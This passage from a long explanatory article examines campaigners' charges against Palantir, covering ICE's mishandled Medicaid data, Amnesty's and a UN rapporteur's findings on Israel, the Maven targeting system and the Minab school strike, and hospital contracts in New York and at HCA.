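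The next day, 7 January, CMS broke the limits by sending ICE a file on millions of people, many of them in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. By March the states suspected a violation (Manganis, 2026, *States Suspect ICE Obtained Medicaid Data Despite Order*). At a hearing on 30 April, Chhabria warned the government that if it could not be careful enough with the data, "it can't use the information". In late May, after officials admitted the mistake, the judge temporarily stopped CMS from sharing data for immigration enforcement.

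ICE was supposed to delete the data it should not have received. In July, CMS accidentally sent ICE the January file again. An ICE official told the court that staff had deleted this second copy and had not used it for law enforcement. A wider search a day later found that half a dozen users still had the first copy, and the official could not promise that there were no others.

Palantir's part became public on 16 July, when the states told the court that ICE had passed the data to the company. Federal officials said that ICE had sent the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and that they had since deleted it from the chat. They also handed over a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told NPR that it had deleted the dataset on the government's instruction, and that its employees see customers' data only to help integrate and analyse it.

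These documents show that Palantir received data ICE had no right to hold, but not that Palantir asked for the file, knew that it broke a court order or loaded it into ELITE. The plan may well have been to load it, since Palantir says its staff get access to data in order to integrate it. But no published record links the January file to an arrest.

The court has not banned ICE from using Medicaid data altogether. The government has asked for access to records on a wider group of immigrants, and the states say ICE's failure to keep track of the files is a reason to refuse. In a later order, the judge told both sides to agree on the scope of the injunction and was unsure how it should apply to people protected by Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

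ELITE may face a separate legal problem. By law, federal agencies that match their records in certain ways must have a written agreement, notify the people concerned, and let them check the data before taking action against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public sign that ICE had done any of this for ELITE, though they could not establish that the law covers the system.

### Amnesty's findings and Palantir's reply

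Amnesty International accused Palantir of helping to suppress protest as well as immigration. Its research concerned "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme that monitors the social media posts and visa status of foreigners, including students who protest about Gaza, and can lead to them losing their visas. Amnesty sent Palantir its draft conclusions on 10 July 2025, received a reply on 24 July, responded on 8 August and published its findings on 20 August.

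| Amnesty's draft | Palantir's reply | Amnesty's response |
|---|---|---|
| The abilities of ImmigrationOS match those of Catch and Revoke. | Palantir does not provide the system for Catch and Revoke. The State Department leads that policy, and the ICE contract has nothing to do with it. | Amnesty had not called Palantir the "operating platform". But ICE arrests people who lose their visas, so ICE's tools are implicated. |
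| ImmigrationOS monitors social media and analyses the sentiment of posts. | Palantir knows of no document that supports this. | Amnesty withdrew the claim that the tool has open-source intelligence abilities. |
| Palantir supplies Customs and Border Protection (CBP) as well as ICE. | Its last contract with CBP ended in 2013. | Amnesty said that its publication would not allege a current contract. |
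| Palantir's products help the government monitor student activists. | Its work for ICE does not do this. | Amnesty asked how Palantir could be sure. |
| The products power enforcement that violates human rights. | This is "misleading and incorrect", although the new work does serve ERO. | Amnesty kept the charge and cited the admission about ERO. |
| Palantir failed to examine the human rights risks properly. | It takes the risks seriously and has published its approach, but contractors should not set government policy. | Amnesty asked to see the risk assessments. |

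Palantir had the stronger argument about students. Amnesty relied on similarities between two systems, and it dropped its point about social media, where the systems were most similar. Yet the published version, Amnesty International's *USA/Global* (2025), still says that ImmigrationOS enables "constant mass monitoring" and plays a key role in identifying people whose visas the government might revoke. The evidence Amnesty kept does not establish either claim. ICE decided in October 2026 to move visa vetting to Foundry, which brings Palantir closer to visa decisions but does not show that the company was involved in Catch and Revoke a year earlier.

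Amnesty had a stronger case on deportation because it could cite Palantir's own earlier statement. In 2020 the company told Amnesty that it had "purposefully declined" contracts with ERO and CBP because it shared Amnesty's concern about serious human rights violations, including "disproportionate immigration enforcement" inside the country. Palantir accepted work for ERO in 2025, under the same president.

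### Where the evidence stops

ICE sets the priorities for arrests, its officers select names, and supervisors approve them. Some protesters say Palantir picks the people ICE arrests, but no published document shows its employees doing so. However, ICE did pay Palantir for "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization", and the public cannot see what rules the software applies.

Two efforts could reveal more about Palantir's work for ICE. Just Futures Law, a group of immigrant rights lawyers, has sued for contracts, training material and messages between ICE and Palantir, 404 Media reported. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives asked DHS and ICE to list every database and app they use for immigration enforcement and to say who built each one, according to Biometric Update.

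There is also no evidence that hospitals' Palantir systems pass patient data to ICE, as many nurses fear. The Medicaid records came from a federal agency, so the January file could have included patients whose hospitals had never used Palantir, and cancelling a hospital's contract would not have kept anyone out of it. Palantir says that each customer's copy of its software is legally and technically separate. That offers hospitals some reassurance but doesn't protect patients whose data the government already has.

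The company also denies that it is building a "master database" of Americans. The EFF replied that it had never accused Palantir of that. It objects to ICE agents being able to search several databases through one screen, which to an agent may be no different from using a master database.

### Palantir's defence and the critics' answer

The best argument for Palantir's work with ICE appeals to democracy. Congress wrote the immigration laws, voters elected a president to enforce them, and courts can stop officials who go too far. A company that refused to supply ICE because it disliked the policy would be putting its own judgement above theirs. In its letter to Amnesty, Palantir wrote that it was "not an oversight authority" and that contractors should leave policy to the government.

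Palantir also says its software makes enforcement more careful. According to its letter to the EFF, the data lets officers check whether a court has put a person's deportation on hold or whether the person has a status that rules it out. An officer without that information is more likely to arrest the wrong person. Unlike a paper file or a shared spreadsheet, the platform also keeps an "indelible audit log" of everything users do in it, so investigators can find out who looked at which record.

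Critics accept that logs can be useful, but only if somebody reads them and acts on them. The EFF asked Palantir what reports of misuse it had received and what it had changed as a result, but Palantir gave no examples. The Medicaid case shows a more basic limit, which is that the log covers only what happens on the platform. The January file was shared in a Teams chat, and ICE took months to find the half a dozen users who had it.

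The democratic argument also has a weakness, because Palantir acts as if it can choose its work. It refused ERO's work in 2020, and told the EFF that it still regularly turns down work that conflicts with its values. It also describes its legal duties as only "the floor" for judging risks. By that standard, showing that ICE's orders are lawful is not enough, and in the case of the January file the orders were not lawful.

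Feng and Stanley hold the Trump administration mainly responsible, but propose tests for how much responsibility a supplier shares. They say nobody would blame Microsoft if immigration agents used Excel. A company is more culpable if it builds tools specially for the deportation campaign, if few others could build them, or if it creates the demand instead of responding to it. Palantir clearly meets the first test, because ICE commissioned ImmigrationOS to carry out Trump's executive orders. ICE's justification for avoiding competitive bidding suggests that Palantir also meets the second.

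There is less evidence on the third point. In a leaked message from around the time of the April 2025 contract, the Palantir executive Akash Jain wrote that the company had "prototyped a new set of data integrations and workflows with ICE" over the previous few weeks. The message shows that Palantir and ICE were working closely together, but not which of them proposed the work.

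## Military use: Israel and the Pentagon's Maven system

The protesters' second charge is that Palantir helps armies kill civilians. Far less is public about its military work than about its work for ICE, where a leaked user guide and court filings show the software in use. Palantir says it supports Israel's war effort but has not said which of its products are involved. US officials have said more about the Maven Smart System, the targeting software Palantir built for the Pentagon. They have confirmed relying on it in the 2026 war with Iran, so the dispute is over whether it contributed to a strike that killed more than 100 schoolchildren.

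### What Palantir agreed with Israel

In January 2024 Palantir's board met in Tel Aviv for the first time, to show solidarity with Israel. While there, Thiel and Karp met Israeli defence officials on 11 January, and the company agreed a "strategic partnership" with the defence ministry. Josh Harris, an executive vice-president who was at the meeting, said the ministry would use Palantir's technology "in support of war-related missions", according to Bloomberg's *Thiel’s Palantir, Israel Agree Strategic Partnership for Battle Tech*. Bloomberg reported that the two sides disclosed no other details, including which technology Palantir would supply.

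Campaigners have added details to their accounts of the deal that Harris did not announce. Bloomberg's article mentioned AIP, which Palantir had launched the year before, as background, describing it as a system that can analyse enemy targets and propose battle plans. In a company profile, BDS Movement (2026) presented AIP as part of the deal, writing that the collaboration "includes the deployment" of it. It also inserted the word "Gaza", in square brackets, into Harris's remark about war-related missions. Both additions are plausible, since Israel was fighting in Gaza at the time and AIP was the obvious product to offer.

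Accounts also differ on when the work began. AFSC dates Israel's use of the software to 2014. *What is Palantir doing in Israel?* (2024), in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, asked whether Palantir could have prevented the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 "had Israel been a customer", which assumes that it was not. The best evidence comes from Palantir itself and favours the earlier date. Francesca Albanese, a UN investigator, cites a letter the company sent her on 22 May 2025 for the statements that the collaboration began long before October 2023 and that Palantir expanded its support for the Israeli military afterwards.

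The public still does not know which units use the software, what data they put into it or whether they have used it to select anyone for attack. AFSC states that the Israeli military has used Palantir's technology to plan attacks in Gaza and Lebanon, but gives no evidence for this in its explainer.

### Albanese's finding

Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, is an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council, and her findings do not bind the UN. In her 2025 report, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, she accused dozens of companies of profiting from Israel's occupation and from what she calls genocide in Gaza. The organisers of the week of action link to this report when they accuse Palantir of enabling genocide.

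She made her case against Palantir in one paragraph. She wrote that there are "reasonable grounds to believe" the company has provided "automatic predictive policing technology", infrastructure for building and deploying military software quickly, and AIP, which she described as combining live battlefield data for automated decision-making. UN investigators often use this standard of proof, which requires enough information to persuade a reasonable person and justify further investigation, but much less than a criminal court would need to convict.

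Six sources support the sentence about products. Three come from Palantir: a blog post announcing a service for governments, the AIP product page and a company filing. The other three are press articles, including one from 2017 in the newspaper Haaretz about Israel jailing Palestinians who fit a "terrorist profile". A product page can't show who bought the product, so the claim that Israel has AIP depends mostly on the articles and on inference from the 2024 partnership. Albanese's statement that Palantir expanded its support for the military is her best supported and her least specific.

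She then argues that Palantir's leaders knew what they were supporting, citing the Tel Aviv board meeting and a remark Karp made in April 2025. When told that Palantir had killed Palestinians in Gaza, Karp answered, "mostly terrorists, that's true". Albanese takes the meeting and the remark as signs of "executive-level knowledge and purpose" regarding Israel's unlawful use of force. The remark makes it hard for Palantir to present itself as a distant supplier of office software. But it is unclear what Karp was conceding, and the remark does not show that he knew of a particular unlawful attack or intended one.

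Albanese told more than 45 of the companies about her allegations, and 18 replied. The UN has Palantir's letter on file, but readers of her report cannot check how fully the company answered. In a public reply to similar accusations, Palantir objected to critics treating genocide as "a foregone conclusion on a contested and unadjudicated matter". South Africa's genocide case against Israel was before the International Court of Justice when Albanese reported, and Israel denies the charge. According to *An economy of genocide*, a Green Left opinion piece that takes her side, Israel and the US responded to her report by repeating old accusations against her.

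### Lavender and the Israeli army's own systems

Albanese distinguishes Palantir's products from the Israeli army's targeting systems, though protest material often treats them as the same thing. She first writes that the Israeli military developed Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?", AI systems that process data and generate lists of targets, and only then discusses Palantir's products.

Palantir says it has "no involvement" with Lavender. It also says that other capabilities critics had linked to it predate the January 2024 partnership, but this proves little by itself, since the company was already working with Israel before then. Palantir further says it has "no relationship to these programs and their use", and nothing in Albanese's report contradicts that. In the same reply, it says it is "proud to support" Israeli defence missions "in other programs and contexts", which it does not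 name.

Some critics infer what Israel did with Palantir's software from what the software can do. An article circulated by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre says that Palantir supplied "the precise capabilities" that let Israel fire three missiles into three clearly marked aid vehicles. But Israel could have carried out that attack with its own technology. Shay Michel, who heads the Tel Aviv office of the investment firm Merlin Ventures, told Globes in January 2024 that "even without Palantir, we have excellent systems today". This also limits what the campaign can achieve, because the army would still have Lavender if Palantir left Israel. Campaigners can reply that a company should not take part in a wrong, even if others would continue it without the company.

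### How Maven turns data into a target

The Pentagon bought Maven because it had more satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports than its analysts could review. Palantir built the system under a $1.3 billion contract, according to Air Force Times. Staff use it to plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, and can do in minutes what used to take hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

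Suppose a US command is looking for mobile missile launchers. A satellite photographs a valley, a drone films the road through it, and a radar picks up something moving. Maven shows all three on one map. An image-recognition model searches the photographs and marks a long vehicle under some trees, with a score of 0.85. The score measures how closely the vehicle resembles the launchers in the model's training pictures, not whether an attack would be lawful.

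An analyst compares the mark with the drone video and older intelligence, decides it is probably a launcher, and proposes it as a target. The software adds coordinates, ranks it against other targets, and suggests a weapon. A commander, advised by a military lawyer, then considers who else is in the valley and approves or rejects the strike.

A building can enter the targeting process without any machine detecting it. Analysts may have recorded it as a barracks ten years ago in a database of military sites that planners now use to draw up a target list. If the army has since moved out and a clinic has moved in, the label stays until somebody changes it. The software can still supply exact coordinates and suggest a suitable missile, and the proposal will look as thorough as one for a real barracks.

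Officials have confirmed that Maven played a large part in the war with Iran. They said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons, Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* for the Arms Control Association. Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. So it is fair to say that the US used Palantir's system to choose targets in Iran, if "choose" includes people selecting from a machine's suggestions. This does not show how any particular building was selected as a target.

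### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) cites Iranian officials who said the missiles killed at least 156 people, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Counts vary, and Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

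The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, three independent experts mandated by the Human Rights Council, published its findings on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike the same day on Lamerd that killed 22 civilians. US Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

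Albanese used the same standard of proof, but the mission had much more direct evidence. It interviewed 73 people for its report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters, and examined satellite images, video and weapon fragments, though Iran did not give it free access to the country. The mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article on the activist site YAC News that quotes the findings at length. A Tomahawk missile hit the lower floor, and a second then hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

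That rules out a stray missile, but it does not mean the US knew it was attacking a school. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that the US had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without checking the intelligence well enough or confirming that the building was still a military target. The mission called this recklessness, which is worse than negligence, because the US was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

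The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school intentionally. In mid-September the Pentagon said its own investigation was still going on, and it has published no findings.

### What links the error to the software

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. Most reporting since then has attributed the mistake to old records that people had failed to correct.

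A preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security, a legal journal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, also described a probable intelligence error on the target list. The correct information was available, since the school had its own website and was active on social media. According to Semafor, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers would have had to compare them with older images to notice the changes, and it is unclear whether anybody asked for that comparison. One analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange information, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

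The idea that a chatbot picked out the school has little support. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, which draws on New York Times reporting, concludes that Claude was unlikely to have been the main cause and that human error was the key factor. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. Maven could still have been involved, because planners also use it to organise targets that people have supplied.

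The most direct link to AI comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said "an overreliance on artificial intelligence" had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. The headline overstates this, since the officials named AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has not published a conclusion. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian magazine's account of the same investigation, names Maven as the AI system involved.

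The officials' claim and the reports of human error can both be true. A false label can sit harmlessly in a database for years until planners act on it without checking, which they are more likely to do if software lets them work too fast for the checks to keep up. If one entry in 200 on a target list is out of date, staff who process 50 targets a day will come across a bad entry about once every four days. If they process 1,000, they will come across five a day, with far less time to spot each one. The number of wrongful strikes could therefore rise twentyfold even if the software made no mistakes of its own.

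Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI could have amplified the faulty intelligence without having created it. This seems the most convincing account of how Maven could have contributed at Minab. It remains an inference, because the public has not seen the target's record in the system or learned how long anyone spent reviewing it.

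Palantir's supporters could draw the opposite lesson, because data integration is meant to prevent failures like an analyst's note never reaching the planners. The Decoder reports that AI is supposed to close such gaps. But the Pentagon already had Maven on the day of the strike. The military needed more integration if the note was in a system that nobody had connected to Maven, but Palantir may share some of the blame if the two were connected and the warning still did not reach the people who needed it. The published accounts do not establish whether they were connected.

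### Karp's case for arming democracies

Karp defends Palantir's military work as a matter of loyalty. Asked about Israel in March 2024, when the company's position had led some employees to leave, he told CNBC that it was "not just about Israel". For him the question was, "Do you believe the West has created a superior way of living?", according to CTech, an Israeli technology site. Two months earlier he had criticised companies that try to "skirt by with no opinion" on Israel, according to CTech's *Palantir supplying Israel with technology to help in war effort* (2024). In its 22-point manifesto, Palantir compares cultures more bluntly, writing that some "have produced vital advances; others remain dysfunctional and regressive". BDS Movement quotes this line as proof of racism.

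A better argument for arming democracies, which does not require ranking cultures, is that their enemies will use AI in war whatever Palantir does. If engineers in democracies refuse to help, their armies will fight with worse information, and civilians as well as soldiers may die as a result. Palantir defends its work for ICE by saying that contractors should leave policy to elected governments, and that argument also applies to war.

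That argument depends on governments answering for what they do. After Minab, the US rejected the UN's findings and kept its own inquiry secret. Voters cannot judge a targeting error they are not allowed to examine, and the supplier is one of the few parties outside government that may know how the system worked.

Critics also argue that a company is responsible for uses of its product that it could foresee. Albanese bases this argument on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it. In a war, a company must check especially carefully for these risks. If it finds it is linked to abuses, it should use its influence over the customer or consider ending the relationship. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, so breaking them is not in itself a crime. Criminal liability would require evidence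 that executives knew of crimes and materially contributed to them, and the public record on Israel does not contain such evidence.

Foreseeability is easier to show, because Palantir has known since at least 2025 that a UN expert suspected its products of assisting unlawful attacks. The company also doesn't play down its role in war. AFSC quotes Karp as saying, "Our weapons software is in every combat situation I'm aware of", and Sankar as comparing the company's Pentagon work to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A company that sells software to help armies act faster can also foresee that some will check their targets less. It could design the software to guard against this, for example by stopping a strike plan when the newest image of a building is several years old. Palantir could meet part of the objection without giving up a customer by saying, as far as military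 secrecy allows, which products Israel's army uses and whether Maven has such safeguards.

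## New York City's public hospitals

New York City's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, hired Palantir in 2023 to help it collect money from insurers. In March 2026, a month after the contract became public, chief executive Mitchell Katz said the system would not renew it. Campaigners count this as one of their wins, but Katz said the hospitals had always meant the arrangement to be temporary.

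### What the hospitals bought

The system is the largest municipal health care provider in the US. It has more than 70 sites, including Bellevue Hospital, and treats over a million people a year. By February 2026 it had paid Palantir nearly $4 million, according to The Intercept (2026), the US news site that broke the story. New York City Council's *Health and Hospitals Corporation Budget Overview* (2026) puts the system's budget for the 2027 fiscal year at $13.13 billion, so the total paid to Palantir equals less than three hours of spending.

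AI CERTs, a company that sells AI qualifications, gives more exact dates and payments in its blog post *NYC Hospitals Drop Palantir Amid Healthcare Data Scrutiny*. On 29 September 2023, according to the post, the two sides signed an agreement on handling patient data. The hospitals paid $500,000 that November, and later paid $900,000 and made repeated payments of $208,333.33, a twelfth of $2.5 million. The two larger payments and twelve of the smaller ones would add up to $3.9 million. The blog is a weak source, but its figures fit The Intercept's total.

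Adam Shrier, a spokesman for the hospitals, told The Intercept that they used Palantir only for "revenue cycle optimization", which means making sure that a hospital bills for all its care and that insurers pay. The software scanned patients' notes to "increase charges captured from missed opportunities", according to the contract papers. Much of the billing was to Medicaid and other public programmes.

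Suppose a woman is hospitalized with pneumonia. Her doctor writes in the notes that she also has kidney disease, which made her harder to treat, but the billing department charges her insurer only for pneumonia. Software that reads the notes can flag the missing diagnosis. A staff member checks it and corrects the bill, which rises from $9,000 to $12,000. About 1,300 corrections of that size would have covered everything the hospitals paid Palantir. The hospitals have not said how much the software recovered.

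The software was also meant to reduce "avoidable denials", in which an insurer rejects a claim that the hospital could have documented better. Shrier said this mattered more now that insurers were using AI to review and refuse claims.

Even when used only for billing, the software needed more than billing data. To find charges that staff have missed, a program has to read doctors' notes, which can mention drug use, violence at home or the country a patient came from. The contract let Palantir work with "protected health information", the US legal term for health records that can be linked to a particular person.

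### De-identified data

Privacy campaigners worried less about the billing work than about a clause that allowed Palantir, with the hospitals' permission, to "de-identify PHI and utilize de-identified PHI for purposes other than research". PHI is protected health information, and de-identifying it means removing the details that show whose it is. Under US health privacy rules, an organisation can do this either by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, Social Security numbers and full dates of birth, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The rules no longer apply to the data after that.

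The quoted words do not specify what Palantir could use the data for. The most obvious use for a software company would be testing and improving its products.

Somebody could work out whose records are in a de-identified file. A file on a million patients might still give each person's sex, year of birth and diagnoses. If half are women and the patients are spread evenly over 80 birth years, about 6,250 of them are women born in 1964. A disease that affects one person in 5,000 would probably show up in only one or two of those women's records. A former colleague who knows that a woman born that year has the disease and went to a city hospital could find her record and read that she was also treated for depression.

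Doctors' notes are harder to make anonymous than a table of diagnoses. A program can delete the patient's name but miss a sentence saying that she was driving the school bus that crashed in Queens last spring. A reader may then be able to find her name in a news report of the crash.

Activists told The Intercept that research shows re-identification is often trivial. That is fair when someone is searching for one person they already know something about. Naming everyone in a file is harder, because it requires a second data set with names and enough of the same details to match. Palantir specialises in joining data sets, which makes re-identification more worrying than with most contractors, but it would still need that second data set.

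Re-identifying patients would also be an indirect way to help ICE. Deportation officers want names and addresses, which de-identification removes, and NPR reported that ICE has already received Medicaid patients' addresses from federal officials. The clause gives patients more reason to worry about their medical privacy than about deportation.

Campaigners have made the clause sound broader than it was. *Palantir in Healthcare* (2026), a factsheet by Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee, quotes Palantir's right to de-identify records and use them but omits that Palantir needed the hospitals' permission. It adds that the clause appears to be standard in Palantir's contracts. The Intercept noted that such terms are common in health data contracts, so Palantir may not have asked for anything unusual. Neither account reports that the hospitals gave permission or that Palantir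 used any de-identified records.

Palantir spokesman Drew Messing told The Intercept that the company uses and shares hospital data only as its contract allows. If true, this rules out secretly passing records to ICE, but it does not settle the question about de-identified data, which the contract allowed Palantir to use if the hospitals agreed. Messing could have answered the critics more fully by saying whether Palantir had ever asked for that permission.

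### From a records request to a council hearing

AFSC obtained the contract through a public records request and gave it to The Intercept, which published its report on 15 February 2026. Kenny Morris of AFSC said it was "unacceptable" for hospital software to come from a company that targets immigrants and supplies the Israeli military. Beth Haroules of the New York Civil Liberties Union called any contract that shared New Yorkers' personal data with Palantir "reckless". Jonathan Westin of the Brooklyn-based Climate Organizing Hub wanted the hospitals to "immediately sever" the contract.

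Two days later The Intercept added the hospitals' response. Shrier defended the work and said the contract was due to expire in the autumn. The reported statement did not say whether the hospitals would renew it.

New York Communities for Change, Planet Over Profit, Make the Road and the Climate Organizing Hub then joined in, calling for an end to the contract and taking their concerns to city council members, according to Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee. Residents testified against the contract before the council's hospitals committee.

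The campaigners had some political leverage. The hospital system is a public corporation, not a city department, but the mayor influences it by appointing members of its board. Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist whom Karp has often criticised, had just become mayor and had nominated Katz for another term. Mamdani's office did not reply to The Intercept's question about the contract in time for its first report, and there is no public evidence that the mayor intervened.

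Katz told the council in mid-March that the hospitals would not renew the contract in October. "We haven't had any problems," he said, but "we always intended it to be a short-term solution" (The Intercept, *Palantir Will No Longer Profit Off of New Yorkers’ Health Data*, 2026). The hospitals' own staff would take over the data analysis.

Katz also rejected the main charge against the contract. He told the council that an "absolute firewall" separated patients' data from Palantir's government customers, including ICE. The public cannot inspect that firewall, but no published evidence shows that data from the city's hospitals reached those customers.

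The residents' testimony may not have influenced Katz's announcement. The Intercept dates Katz's testimony to 16 March, but tldrgov's *Committee on Hospitals* (2026), a summary of a council agenda, lists the hospitals' budget hearing on 20 March. That agenda scheduled the hospitals' managers for 11:30 a.m. and the public for 1 p.m. If the residents spoke at the same hearing as Katz, they probably did so after he announced that the contract would end. They may have testified at an earlier meeting, but the campaigners' factsheet gives no date.

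### Whether the contract has ended

The contract has probably ended, but neither the hospitals nor Palantir seems to have confirmed this publicly. Katz's statement in March was about the future. AFSC and Popular Democracy were calling it a "former" contract in June, about four months before it was due to run out. AFSC's list of wins records the decision under March, and the entries for October and November do not mention New York's hospitals.

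The hospitals have also said little about the replacement. Katz said the work would move in-house, but it is not clear whether that means a new program, a system the hospitals already owned or more people reading notes. It is also unclear whether the change will save money. The hospitals would no longer pay Palantir an annual fee, but they would need their own engineers, and they could lose more in unbilled care than they save if the in-house software misses charges that Palantir's would have found.

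The answer would help test campaigners' claim that Palantir's software is hard to remove but that other suppliers could do the same job. New York was a fairly easy case because the hospitals used Palantir for one task and Katz gave them at least six months' notice. If their billing holds up, that will be good evidence that a hospital can replace Palantir for this kind of work, but not that it could as easily replace a system that also manages beds and staff.

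Palantir may keep some data from the contract after it ends. US health privacy rules require a contractor to return or destroy identifiable patient data at the end of a contract, where feasible, but they don't require this for de-identified data. If the hospitals ever let Palantir create a de-identified dataset, the company may be able to keep it unless the contract says otherwise. The hospitals could resolve this concern by stating that they never gave permission.

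### How much credit the campaign can claim

AFSC's list of wins says the hospitals' leaders announced their decision "following" AFSC's records request, The Intercept's reporting and the demands of community groups. The announcement did come after all three. The factsheet goes further, saying under the heading "We can win" that the hospitals "dropped" the contract "following organizer pressure". It does not mention Katz's explanation.

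The timing offers some support for Katz. In February, two days after the story broke and before most of the local organising, the hospitals said the contract would expire in the autumn. If the signing date on the AI CERTs blog is right, a three-year term would have run out at the end of September 2026, so the autumn date could well have been in the contract from the start. The hospitals also kept Palantir until then, although ending the contract early would have done more to calm the protests.

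But an expiring contract can still be renewed, and the hospitals did not publicly rule out renewal until March. In February Shrier still called it "critical" to collect all the insurance money the hospitals were owed. Katz said the plan had "always" been to stop, but no public document from before The Intercept's report supports this. Public managers also have a reason to deny that protesters changed their minds, because admitting it would encourage more protests. A budget request or job advertisement for the in-house team, dated before February, would largely settle the matter.

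Without one, the fairest conclusion is that the campaign exposed the contract and made it much harder to renew, but may not have changed the outcome. Its claim to have exposed the contract is strong, because few New Yorkers could have objected to the deal before AFSC obtained the papers, and without them Katz might never have had to explain it to the council. The week of action's protests cannot have influenced the decision, since Katz had announced it six months earlier.

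Campaigners are already using the case to press for changes elsewhere. Michael Kink, who runs the Strong Economy For All Coalition in New York, said it should be "the first step" towards ending all the city's contracts with Palantir and removing the company from public pension funds. *Mount Sinai*, a petition on Change.org, asks the private hospital group of that name to follow the public system's example.

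The petition says there is a "proven risk" that Mount Sinai's use of Palantir will give ICE access to patients' data. The public hospitals' decision to leave Palantir does not support that claim, because Katz said there had been no problems and gave a different reason. Mount Sinai would also have more to replace, since according to the petition it uses Palantir for staff schedules and bed placement as well as for dealing with insurers.

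## HCA Healthcare and the nurses' union

The main issue at HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the US, is scheduling, which Palantir's software also handles at Mount Sinai. HCA has 186 hospitals in 20 states, according to Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee. It schedules many of its nurses' shifts with Timpani, a program it built with Palantir. National Nurses United (NNU) represents more than 10,000 nurses at 19 HCA hospitals, according to the union's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026). The union wants HCA to end its contracts with Palantir, but HCA has kept extending Timpani to more hospitals.

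### What private hospitals use the software for

Palantir developed its hospital product in 2021 with Tampa General Hospital in Florida and the Cleveland Clinic, a large non-profit hospital group based in Ohio. Palantir assigned four people to the work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Palantir poised for big healthcare expansion*. Palantir's slide deck *AI for Hospitals* (2025) lists bed capacity, staffing, billing, clinical care and research among the product's uses. According to Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee, MaineHealth uses Palantir's software to automate its communications with insurers, Nebraska Medicine uses it to try to discharge patients faster, and Lifepoint Health, which runs more than 60 acute hospitals, uses Palantir's Foundry platform to detect sepsis.

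The Cleveland Clinic signed a ten-year deal for a system it calls the Virtual Command Center, which it says has three parts. Hospital 360 shows nurse managers which beds are free, Staffing Matrix compares the nurses on each unit with the patients expected there, and OR Stewardship checks the operating theatres' schedules for gaps. Managers used to collect these figures by phone and from several sources. The software makes forecasts, but managers and a central staffing team decide where nurses go.

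Timpani is a program that writes work schedules at HCA hospitals. HCA began working with Palantir in January 2023 and launched Timpani at nine sites that year. By November 2026 it was in more than 130 HCA hospitals, about 70 per cent of the chain. The hospital count is the company's, as reported in *IA 'esclaviza' a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in the Mexican newspaper El Financiero.

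Accounts differ on who made Timpani. Campaigners say Palantir designed it. *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, an article by Justice for the American Medical Association, calls it "developed internally" and does not mention Palantir. HCA Healthcare says on its own news site that its staff developed Timpani "in collaboration with Palantir", using an algorithm that follows set rules. This is the most specific account and probably the most accurate. If it is right, HCA shares the blame for a bad schedule, because somebody at HCA had to choose or approve the rules.

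### How a forecast becomes a shift

Timpani combines a forecast of patient numbers with profiles of the roles each nurse can fill and the shifts they prefer. It tries millions of combinations and produces the schedule that best fits HCA's rules, according to HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025). A manager then reviews the schedule. Nurses use a phone app to ask for days off, see who they are working with and pick up extra shifts.

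In a hypothetical ward, each nurse should have no more than five patients. Three weeks ahead, the software forecasts 25 patients for a Tuesday night, so the ward needs five nurses. The program looks for five who have not asked for the night off and have the right mix of skills and experience. The manager approves the list. But on Tuesday the ward has 30 patients and needs a sixth nurse. Unless the manager can find a volunteer or borrow someone from another ward, each nurse will have six patients.

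This can happen even if the forecast is right on average. The ward will still have more than 25 patients on about half of all nights, and five nurses are too few for 26. A hospital can protect itself by scheduling six, but on quiet nights it will then pay for a nurse it does not need or send one home.

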